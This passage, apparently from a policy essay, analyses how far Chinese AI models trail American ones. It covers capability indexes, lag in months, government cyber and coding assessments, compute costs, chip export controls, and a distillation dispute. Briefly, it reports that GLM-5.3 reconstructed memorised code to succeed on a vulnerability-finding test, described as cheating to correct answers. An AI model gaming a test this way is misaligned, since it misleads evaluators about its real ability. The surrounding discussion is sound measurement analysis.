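The derivation above treated the models' abilities as known. We can estimate them with item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams. In textbooks such as the Stanford AIMS Lab's, θ stands for ability and β for difficulty.

The best-known scale of this kind for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, by finding the values that together best predict all the observed scores. A model gets a high ability value by doing well on benchmarks that other strong models do badly on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that this allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones can still distinguish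 the models.

ECI has no ceiling, so a constant difference in ability stays constant on the scale. The post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A percentage of an ECI value is therefore meaningless, as is a percentage of an Arena rating. But a gap of 20 points is the distance between those two models, which came out 14 months apart.

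*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous blogger, provides evidence that the S-curve matters in practice. It predicts ECI values from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores between 0 and 100. A straight line fitted badly. Converting the index to log-odds first, which undoes the S-curve, cut the average error by 37%. So even an average of bounded scores from many tests compresses differences near its ends, roughly as the table predicts.

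A single number still can't describe a model whose abilities are uneven. The *four axis* post estimates four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for AI models, and partly because Epoch itself has found more than one dimension in the scores. If Chinese developers concentrate on coding, an average will understate their models' coding ability and overstate their other abilities. The estimates are also imprecise. In Epoch's data from late 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 144.6, with an interval from 141.0 to 147.2. Epoch finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, so that interval covers about five months of frontier progress.

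### Months of lag

A lag in months is easier to picture than an ECI difference. scaling01 distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and the forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The forward-looking lag is a forecast, and nearly all published figures are backward-looking.

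Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day. It takes the best ECI score any Chinese model had reached by that day, then finds the last day on which the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag is the time between those two dates. Since 2023 it has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14.

A lag calculated this way grows by one day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then drops. Measurements made in the week of a Chinese launch, when press interest is highest, are usually below the average lag.

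The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it topped the index for about a year, as Epoch AI notes, while no later model has led for much more than three months. American rivals also needed about a year to pass GPT-4. The gap has therefore narrowed partly because OpenAI lost its unusually long lead, which had little to do with the controls, and partly because of Chinese progress.

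The lag also depends on whether a model is dated from its first internal use, its announcement or its release. In the data to late 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so the lag had grown to about eight months by the end of the year. But OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, and counting from then makes the lag 12 months. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff were using a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Developers in both countries have unreleased models, and outsiders don't know how far ahead of the released ones they are.

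Converting between points and months requires knowing how fast the frontier is advancing, and that rate has changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024. A developer that stayed seven months behind would have trailed by about 4 ECI points before the change and about 8 points after it. The gap would seem to widen on the index, while on an old test the same developer would seem to be catching up.

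Epoch AI's figures for open and closed models show how much the measured lag depends on the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, 8 points should take about seven months. Epoch's figure is only four because it uses a deliberately generous test. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch requires a strictly higher estimate, the lag becomes six months.

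The gap between open and closed models is a rough stand-in for the US–China gap, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The seven-month gap for 2023 to 2025 and the four-month gap for 2026 compare different groups of models under different rules, so they don't show that the gap nearly halved. The 2026 figure is comparable to Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, which put open models three months and about 7 points behind. By that comparison, the gap grew slightly. Epoch adds that four months may understate the true gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading closed labs don't always release their best models.

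### How a revised index moves the gap

Epoch estimates all abilities and difficulties together, so new scores for one model can shift the values of others, including models that nobody has touched for months. Its published values for the same three models changed between the two analyses:

| | Data to late 2025 | Data to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.99 | 153.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.60 | 146.46 |
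| Difference | 9.39 | 6.99 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 146.76 | 147.27 |

The measured gap between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank by 2.4 points, or about two months of frontier progress. Google and DeepSeek had released these models by December 2025, so the whole change came from the measurement.

The effect on a lag can be larger because a small change in a score can move a model across the one-point tolerance. In the earlier data, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 2.2 points below o3, and no other Chinese model had matched o3 either. The lag on 1 December 2025, counted from o3's release, was therefore seven and a half months. In the later data, DeepSeek-V3.2 is 0.8 points below o3, which counts as equal. The lag is then counted from the release of the next American model that was clearly better, which was GPT-5 in August 2025 at the latest. That reduces the lag for the same day to between four and six months,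 depending on the score of o3-pro, a stronger version of o3.

An index that averages scores can also move because its owner adds or drops a test. Suppose a leader averages 60 and a follower 54 on nine benchmarks, and the owner adds a tenth on which they score 50 and 20. The averages become 59 and 50.6, and the gap grows from 6 points to 8.4 without any new model. Artificial Analysis changed its method in the autumn of 2026, and Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added benchmarks, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware).

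Revisions often improve an index, since old questions leak into training data and tests that every model passes should be dropped. But a trend in the gap is only valid if every point comes from the same version of the index, and this is rarely checked in articles that compare this month's gap with last spring's.

### One model, several lags

The estimated gap can depend heavily on the index used. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on ECI. The ECI range could change, because the blogger calculated the model's ECI value from preliminary results. The two indexes also lead to different forecasts. If trend lines through each country's best models are extended, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never do on ECI. Neither extrapolation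 deserves much trust, since both assume that each side's rate of progress will continue.

scaling01 prefers ECI because people choose the weights in the Artificial Analysis index by hand, and 58% of the weight is on agents and short coding problems. Those are also tasks on which developers can easily optimise for a public score. The blogger still grants that the index tracks everyday usefulness, and for a question about which model a company should buy, the smaller lag may be the relevant one. The controls are supposed to affect what Chinese developers can build at the frontier, so the broader scale fits this question better.

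The latest broad estimates are close to Epoch's long-run average. In late November 2026 Tom's Hardware cited an Epoch report that put the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. That compares two named models, so it isn't quite the day-by-day lag described above. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported from its own tests that GLM-5.3's predecessor was about level with an American model six months older. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that ECI consistently shows China "nowhere close to catching up". Qian is right that the index has never shown a Chinese model at the frontier, but "nowhere close" is a strong phrase for a gap of half a year.

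If the lag is six or seven months rather than Graylin's two or three, the controls could have had a larger effect. Even if more expensive compute adds five months to the lag, as a crude estimate suggests, Chinese models would still be behind without the controls. This doesn't make the estimate more likely to be true, but the small size of the gap no longer counts against it.

Even a well-measured lag combines causes that a policymaker would want to separate. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a LessWrong post from December 2026, divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that derives from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or training on the outputs of American models. The post is about what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down,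 but the same division matters for the controls. Two Chinese laboratories could both be six months behind, but if American releases stopped, one that learns from each release would make much less progress, while one that relies on its own chips and ideas would keep going.

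## Separate cheap tasks from expensive ones

A Chinese model with an average lag of six months might trail by six months on everything, or it might match the leaders on some tasks and trail badly on others. The follower reading predicts that it will match them on tasks that need little compute and trail on tasks that need a lot. In July 2026 a US government office tested a Chinese model and found a split that looks like this. It is harder to show that compute causes the split, because a model can also trail on a task that is merely new, or do well on one whose answers it has already seen.

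### The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and let anyone download its parameters. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished testing it three weeks later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares its scores on nine benchmarks with those of other models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricts access to. The last column here shows each gap divided by its standard error, which is explained below.

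| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | School competition maths | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.0 ± 3.5 | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition maths | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 99.5 ± 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition maths | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 97.7 ± 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
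| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 83.0 ± 2.7 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 14.3 | 5.9 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 26.3 | 6.5 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on a browser engine | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 35.8 | 25 |
| PortBench | Rewriting tools in another programming language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 38.4 | 7.5 |

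The ± figures are standard errors, which measure how much a score typically varies by chance. SWE-bench Verified has 489 problems, so a score of 75.3% has a standard error of √(0.753 × 0.247 / 489), or the 2.0 points shown in the table. The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For PortBench that is √(4.5² + 2.5²) = 5.1 points, and the gap is 7.5 times as large, which chance almost never produces. On GPQA Diamond the gap is about half a standard error, so the two models may well be equally good at those questions.

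CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips. To check its setup for mistakes, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. All the models used the same agent program, with limits of 300 messages on ExploitBench and a million tokens per task on PortBench. Text the model read counted less toward the token limit. CAISI switched off the filters that block dangerous requests to the American models, so refusals shouldn't explain much of their scores.

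Standard errors don't cover differences in how testers set up a model. On the maths tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it, a bigger difference than any maths gap in the table. Later in July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint test of another Chinese model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, nearly three standard errors above its score in the table. Either difference could reverse the order on a maths test, but neither is nearly large enough to close the ExploitBench gap.

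For an overall comparison, CAISI applied item response theory to 35 models and 15 benchmarks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, putting it six months behind. On cyber tasks alone, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, putting it four months behind.

CAISI may have a conflict of interest. As CAISI states, it belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce, which also houses the office that writes the chip controls. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI likely has a political agenda. It notes that CAISI described a widening gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the independent Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap.

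It isn't clear which way such an agenda would push the scores, though, since a large gap suggests that the controls work and a small one helps officials who want stricter controls. CAISI also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and the British institute got similar cyber results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long ones. The two institutes work together, so their results aren't fully independent. Outsiders can rerun the public ExploitBench, but they have to trust CAISI's results on PortBench, which it wrote and keeps private.

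### What "expensive" can mean

CAISI reports scores but doesn't estimate what each task costs, so calling PortBench expensive and GPQA cheap is an inference, which also depends on the kind of cost meant.

Training compute is the amount of computation used to produce a model that can do the task. People who argue about chips usually mean this kind of compute, but the amount is hard to check because leading developers publish little about how they train their models.

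A finished model needs far more compute for some tasks than for others. A multiple-choice question can take a few thousand tokens, while a PortBench task can use up the full million. AISI's longest tests allow 100 million tokens a run, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Neither amount would stop a serious developer. CAISI gave every model the same limits and ran GLM-5.2 on American chips, so a shortage of chips for running models in China can't have directly lowered the model's scores.

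Training a model on long tasks can still take a lot of computing power. Developers now improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks that a computer can score automatically. Suppose a model practises 10,000 tasks, 100 times each. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the practice uses 10 billion tokens, and if it takes a million, the practice uses a trillion. A developer with few chips could have enough computing power for the short tasks but have to cut back on the long ones.

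Discovery cost is the compute that goes into failed experiments. If nine approaches out of ten fail, the first developer to solve a problem may have to run all ten, while a follower who learns which one worked runs only that one. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) describes a Chinese laboratory that was developing techniques similar to those of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, around the time Sora was released. The laboratory lacked the compute to apply them to videos longer than a few seconds.

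The controls can raise all of these costs for a Chinese company. But with or without controls, any follower avoids much of the discovery cost, and any small company struggles with the training cost. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. If the ordinary-follower claim is right, a company that size would trail on expensive tasks even if Washington let it buy any chip.

### Why a given result gets cheaper

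Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of how tasks move from expensive to cheap. A developer invests i dollars in training. Hardware turns the dollars into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders move ahead while others reach the level the biggest spenders had before.

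For image recognition, the paper reports that the price of a given amount of computation halved about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the number of operations needed about every nine months. Together, these cut the cost of a given result by a factor of 2^(12/24) × 2^(12/9), or about 3.6, each year. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell at a similar rate, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, which is a factor of about 200 in four years, or 3.8 a year.

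Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a training run every year and a follower spends $10 million. If the cost of reaching a given result falls by a factor of 3.6 each year, the leader's first result costs $28 million after one year and just under $8 million after two, so the follower can reproduce it before the second year is over. After two years, the leader's $100 million buys a result that would have cost nearly $1.3 billion at the start. The follower can then do everything the leader could do at the start, but it can't yet do the leader's newer tasks.

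In this example, the follower pattern appears without any export controls. The two companies tie on saturated tests because the leader has almost no points left to gain, so the follower can catch up.

Real followers tend to be quicker than the one in this example, because they can copy methods and learn from models that others release. Pilz and colleagues also give reasons leaders might extend their lead. Leaders' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and they increasingly keep their algorithms secret, so followers benefit less from some improvements.

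For language models, Hampton cites an estimate by researchers at MIT and Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight to nine months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, better algorithms alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 a year. The period ends before long reinforcement learning runs became a large part of training, so the estimate may not describe models like GLM-5.2 well.

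AISI's prices are more recent, but they measure the cost of using a model. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Although prices include profit margins and tasks that both models always solve are probably the easier ones, the price of a given result clearly fell fast in 2026.

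### One flagship model and everything else

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, applied similar reasoning to whole countries in a 2025 RAND commentary. He put the American share of total compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%. He argued that controls affect an entire economy more easily than they affect a single training run, because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models. He compared China to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make one flagship product but can't make many copies of it or try out many new products.

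Take the world's compute as 100 units and suppose that training a flagship model uses 3. The United States spends 3 of its 77 units on it, about 4%. China spends 3 of its 12, or 25%. The two flagships could be equally good, but the United States would have 74 units left for experiments, other companies' models and users, and China would have 9. The ratio in what is left over is more than 8 to 1, larger than the 6.4 to 1 in the totals. (Heim's text says "roughly 10 times", which his own percentages don't quite support.)

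If Heim is right, the controls could be setting China back a lot even if the best US and Chinese models tie on benchmarks, because benchmarks don't measure how many experiments labs can run or how many users they can serve. He also expected the controls to matter more as training runs grow. He estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's best chips, along with more electricity and engineering.

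Heim expected Chinese models to catch up, but if experiments are what makes models better, a country that can run far fewer of them should fall behind on its flagship model too. These claims are consistent only if Chinese companies can use the results of other people's experiments or waste fewer of their own. Both seem partly true. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter post on how Chinese laboratories keep pace, describes Z.ai as likely "far more compute efficient" than OpenAI or Anthropic.

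Heim also expected limited compute to restrict the number of Chinese companies at the frontier. So far this looks doubtful. In November 2025 CAISI saw "growing depth" in China's AI sector, with more companies developing models, and the following year Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all released strong ones. Several companies have come close to the frontier but none has led it, so a limit may still exist at the very top.

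He is most likely to be right about serving users, with one qualification. Because Z.ai publishes its parameters, other people can run its models on their own chips, as CAISI did. The Interconnects post describes running open models mostly through American services such as Fireworks and Baseten. A shortage of chips in China therefore limits what Chinese companies can offer at home and sell as a service, but it doesn't stop customers abroad from using Chinese models.

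### Expensive, or only new

Cyber has some of the largest score gaps in the table, but CAISI's estimates in months suggest that it isn't one of the expensive tasks, with a lag of four months on cyber and six overall. Timing probably explains the large score gaps. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. GLM-5.2 came out only two months later, so it could trail by many points and still be only a few months behind.

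GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Interconnects quotes the company as saying that it only scaled post-training. Post-training comes after a model has learned to predict text, and it includes reinforcement learning. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

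That score isn't comparable to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though the two are close. Z.ai combined everything the model achieved on a task across three revisions, according to the model's documentation, *GLM-5.3* (2026), which can only raise the score relative to a single revision. Anthropic's own comparison is better evidence. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic has no obvious reason to overstate a Chinese competitor's abilities, though it has an interest in warning about open models.

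If attacking browser engines had needed a training run that Z.ai couldn't afford, the company shouldn't have come this close within two months and without a new base model. So the gap in July came at least partly from American companies getting there first. Z.ai said it used more compute on post-training, but it's unclear how much, so the task may still have needed a fair amount.

Meanwhile, the leading American models had improved again. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that they averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench in the joint test of late July. They gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 tasks, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so on none. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks in tests by the security firm Irregular, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

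The lag in months can distinguish new tasks from expensive ones better than the gap in points can. Followers should match a task that is only new after about the usual delay, but take longer to match an expensive one. AISI's results slightly favour expense as the explanation. GLM-5.2 trailed by about four months on 70 short tasks and by almost seven on long simulated attacks on company networks. In the main simulation, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

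A difference of less than three months can't settle much when it comes from a handful of simulations that AISI treats as weaker evidence. Estimates for the next model, GLM-5.3, differ by a similar amount. The Straits Times reports that the US standards institute put it about four months behind on cyber, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates six to seven months using Epoch AI's cyber index.

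Release dates also distort these lags. Interconnects argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic spend months testing theirs first. Chinese developers can use those months to keep improving their scores. A task that takes many months to match might then seem to take only a few, making it look cheaper than it is.

### Leaked questions and bought practice

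The other objection is that Chinese models may only look good on the cheap tasks. GPQA and the maths competitions are public, so their questions and answers can end up in training data. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a benchmark CAISI never published, so no developer could have trained on it.

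Irregular found direct evidence of memorised answers in GLM-5.3 when it asked the model to find flaws planted in open-source software. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some of those runs, the model had already found the flaw and used the remembered code only to support its finding. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation inflates scores on both sides and would narrow the measured gap only if Chinese models relied on it more.

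CAISI's scores allow a rough check of whether leaked questions helped GLM-5.2 in particular. If they did, it should trail by clearly more on the private PortBench than on the public SWE-bench Verified. The comparison should use log-odds, because gaps in percentage points shrink near the top of a scale.

| American model | Lead over GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified (log-odds) | Lead over GLM-5.2 on PortBench (log-odds) |
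|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview fit the suspicion about leaks, but the result for Opus 4.8 doesn't. The two tests also measure different skills, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with leaks. The gap on ExploitBench is large even though the test is public, so publishing a test doesn't by itself let a Chinese model catch up on it.

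Developers can also target a benchmark without seeing its questions. Interconnects says that many companies routinely buy training data for the benchmarks they trail on, and that American data companies now sell to Chinese laboratories, possibly offering the same practice environments that American developers use. A task can become cheap for a follower when the practice material is for sale.

A newer test suggests that Chinese models aren't merely repeating their training data. The Israeli company A Security built web applications with planted flaws specifically for its test, so no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating all five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test didn't include any Anthropic model,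 and Google's entry was from its smaller Flash line. Finding planted flaws in medium-sized web applications may also have already needed little compute by November 2026.

CAISI's table can't fully separate the effect of task cost from the effect of leaked questions, because its only private capability benchmark is also one of the hardest. Unpublished science questions as difficult as GPQA would help. If GLM-5.2 tied with Mythos Preview on those too, leaked questions couldn't explain the tie.

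## List the assumptions each reading needs

GLM-5.2 tied with Mythos Preview on graduate-level science questions, but the tie shows equal ability only if the answers weren't in GLM-5.2's training data. Philosophers call this an auxiliary assumption, meaning one that has to be added before the main claim predicts anything about a test score. Both readings of the narrowing gap need several. Much of the public argument about chip controls is about these assumptions, including how many chips reached China, whether Chinese laboratories copied Claude, and whether Alibaba is short of chips or of money.

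### Duhem's problem

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, described the difficulty in the early twentieth century. A physicist can't predict an observation from a hypothesis alone, but also has to assume things about the instruments, the surroundings and other theories. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (Duhem, quoted in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

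Astronomers faced this problem twice with Newton's theory of gravity. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and their work led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers again kept the theory and proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit. The reasoning was the same both times, so nobody could have told from it alone which proposed planet was real.

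### Dividing the blame

Bayesian philosophers try to work out how much blame each part of the bundle deserves. Suppose you bake a loaf from a new recipe and it comes out flat. You were 80% sure of the recipe and 90% sure that the yeast was alive. Assume that a good recipe with live yeast always works and that anything else always fails. Before you opened the oven, the possibilities were:

- good recipe, live yeast: 72%
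- good recipe, dead yeast: 8%
- bad recipe, live yeast: 18%
- bad recipe, dead yeast: 2%

The flat loaf rules out the 72%. The recipe is good in 8 of the remaining 28 points, so your confidence in it drops to 29%, while your confidence in the yeast drops only to 64%. The philosopher Michael Strevens gave a general formula in 2001 for cases like this, in which the failure shows only that the claim and the assumption aren't both true. If the two are independent, it comes to

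new P(claim) = P(claim) × (1 − P(assumption)) / (1 − P(claim) × P(assumption))

If the yeast packet had expired two years ago, you might have been only 20% sure the yeast was good, and the formula would leave you 76% sure of the recipe. The more you doubted an assumption beforehand, the less a failed prediction should lower your confidence in the claim.

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, adds that the blame also depends on how well the rival theories did. His example is the Moon's slow acceleration, which Laplace seemed to have explained with Newton's theory until Adams found a mistake in Laplace's calculation. The prediction also assumed that nothing, such as tidal friction, was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Dorling supposes that an astronomer of the time gave Newton's theory a 90% probability and this assumption 60%.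 The formula above would cut these to 78% and 13%.

But Newton's main rivals couldn't explain the Moon's motion either. Dorling estimates that astronomers gave only about 2% of their total probability for rival theories to ones that would produce such an effect. With that figure, Newton's theory stays at 89.7% and the assumption about the Earth's rotation falls to 0.3%. Even an astronomer who starts at 90% for the assumption and 60% for the theory ends at 7% and 56%.

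Dorling thinks such rescues rarely work in the social sciences, because it is usually easy to find a plausible rival theory that predicted the awkward result. Marx expected workers' living standards to fall under capitalism. They rose, as most rival theories would have predicted, so an excuse invented afterwards couldn't save much of his theory.

If someone expected chip controls to keep Chinese models years behind and now blames the narrowing gap on leaked chips, their original claim should still lose a good deal of credibility, because rival views make the narrowing unsurprising. The exception is if there was independent reason to believe that chips had leaked.

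### What the failure reading needs

Convergence supports the claim that the controls make little difference only if four other things are true:

- The controls were in force on the compute that Chinese developers used.
- The controls had time to act before the models in question appeared.
- The benchmark tracks the capability that matters.
- The catch-up didn't depend on American models.

If one of these is false, Chinese models could have caught up even though strict controls, given time, would hold them back a lot.

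**Were the controls in force?** Up to 2025, most Chinese training ran on Western chips, many of which were legal. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Domestic chips have gained ground since. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) puts their share of China's AI chip market at nearly 41% in 2025. Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023.

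| Source of compute | Scale | Legal under US rules? |
|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800, sold until late 2023 | DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s | Yes |
| Nvidia chips delivered in 2024 | About 1 million, mostly cut-down versions | Yes |
| Dies that TSMC made for Huawei through a proxy | Over 2 million (Blablová and Rahman) or about 3 million (RAND) | No |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | Tens of thousands | No |
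| H200s under licence, 2026 | $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter | Yes |
| Rented data centres abroad | Hard to count, since no chip enters China | Mostly, until Washington moved to limit it in November 2026 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 200,000 Huawei Ascend 910Bs in 2024; for 2026, plans for 750,000 Ascend 950PRs and 500,000 Cambricon chips | Not American exports, though the equipment controls limit production |

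The rows overlap, because Huawei's 2024 chips probably contain TSMC's dies. The counts also mix strong chips with weak ones. Blablová and Rahman describe the million Nvidia chips of 2024 as mostly H800s and H20s, and presumably most were H20s, since the H800 had needed a licence from late 2023. An H20 is about a sixth as powerful as an H200, which does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so a million H20s equal roughly 170,000 H100s. Heim estimated that the TSMC dies equal about a million H100s, and even the lower estimate of two million dies would equal almost 700,000 at his conversion rate. Smuggling gets far more press but looks small by comparison. Heim makes the same point about the number of chips in his RAND commentary.

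But it matters how Chinese companies used the compute. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huawei's software is younger than Nvidia's and crashes more often. Huawei has trained models on its own chips, but the runs it had disclosed by mid-2025 used several thousand chips, while the largest American training clusters had hundreds of thousands. So the biggest leak mostly supplied chips that leading developers preferred not to train on. It still helped them indirectly, because running finished models on Ascend chips frees Nvidia chips for training.

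Renting is the hardest part to measure. Chan lists it with smuggling among the likely reasons Chinese laboratories trail so closely, but he gives no figures for either. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) find that about 75% of the computing performance in their data is in the United States and 15% is in China. They caution that a machine's location doesn't show who uses it, because many are available through the cloud.

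So the first assumption holds only for the loose policy that Washington actually ran.

**Did the controls have time to act?** This depends on the product. For high-bandwidth memory, they probably did not. Word of the December 2024 restrictions leaked that July, and Chinese firms bought enough memory for the next few years, according to RAND. A Chinese model from the summer of 2026 may therefore be no evidence of whether the memory rule works.

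A stockpile of chips quickly becomes less useful. Pilz and colleagues find that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025. If that continued, a cluster that matched the world's largest in late 2023 would have about a sixteenth of the largest one's performance three years later (2.5³ is 15.6). Stockpiled chips are a good explanation for R1 in January 2025, but explaining a model released in 2027 would also require a newer source of chips, such as H20s or rented machines.

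**Does the benchmark track what matters?** Leaked questions, saturated tests and specialised models are all reasons to doubt that it does. GLM-5.3 handles only text, and Interconnects considers it probably narrower than the leading Claude and GPT models, whose makers have to serve many more kinds of customer. The newsletter also notes that Z.ai's share price responds to its position on public indexes. That gives the company an unusually direct reason to care about scores, although the post treats the scores as genuine.

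Even a perfect benchmark would not refute Heim's argument that total compute limits how widely a country can use its models. But a benchmark is an appropriate test of what Chinese developers can build.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax, aimed mainly at reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

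Anthropic also argues that people who don't know about these campaigns wrongly take the laboratories' fast progress as proof that the controls don't work. If Anthropic is right, the failure reading's fourth assumption is false. But Anthropic supports the controls and competes with these companies, and it holds the account records that outsiders would need to check the accusation.

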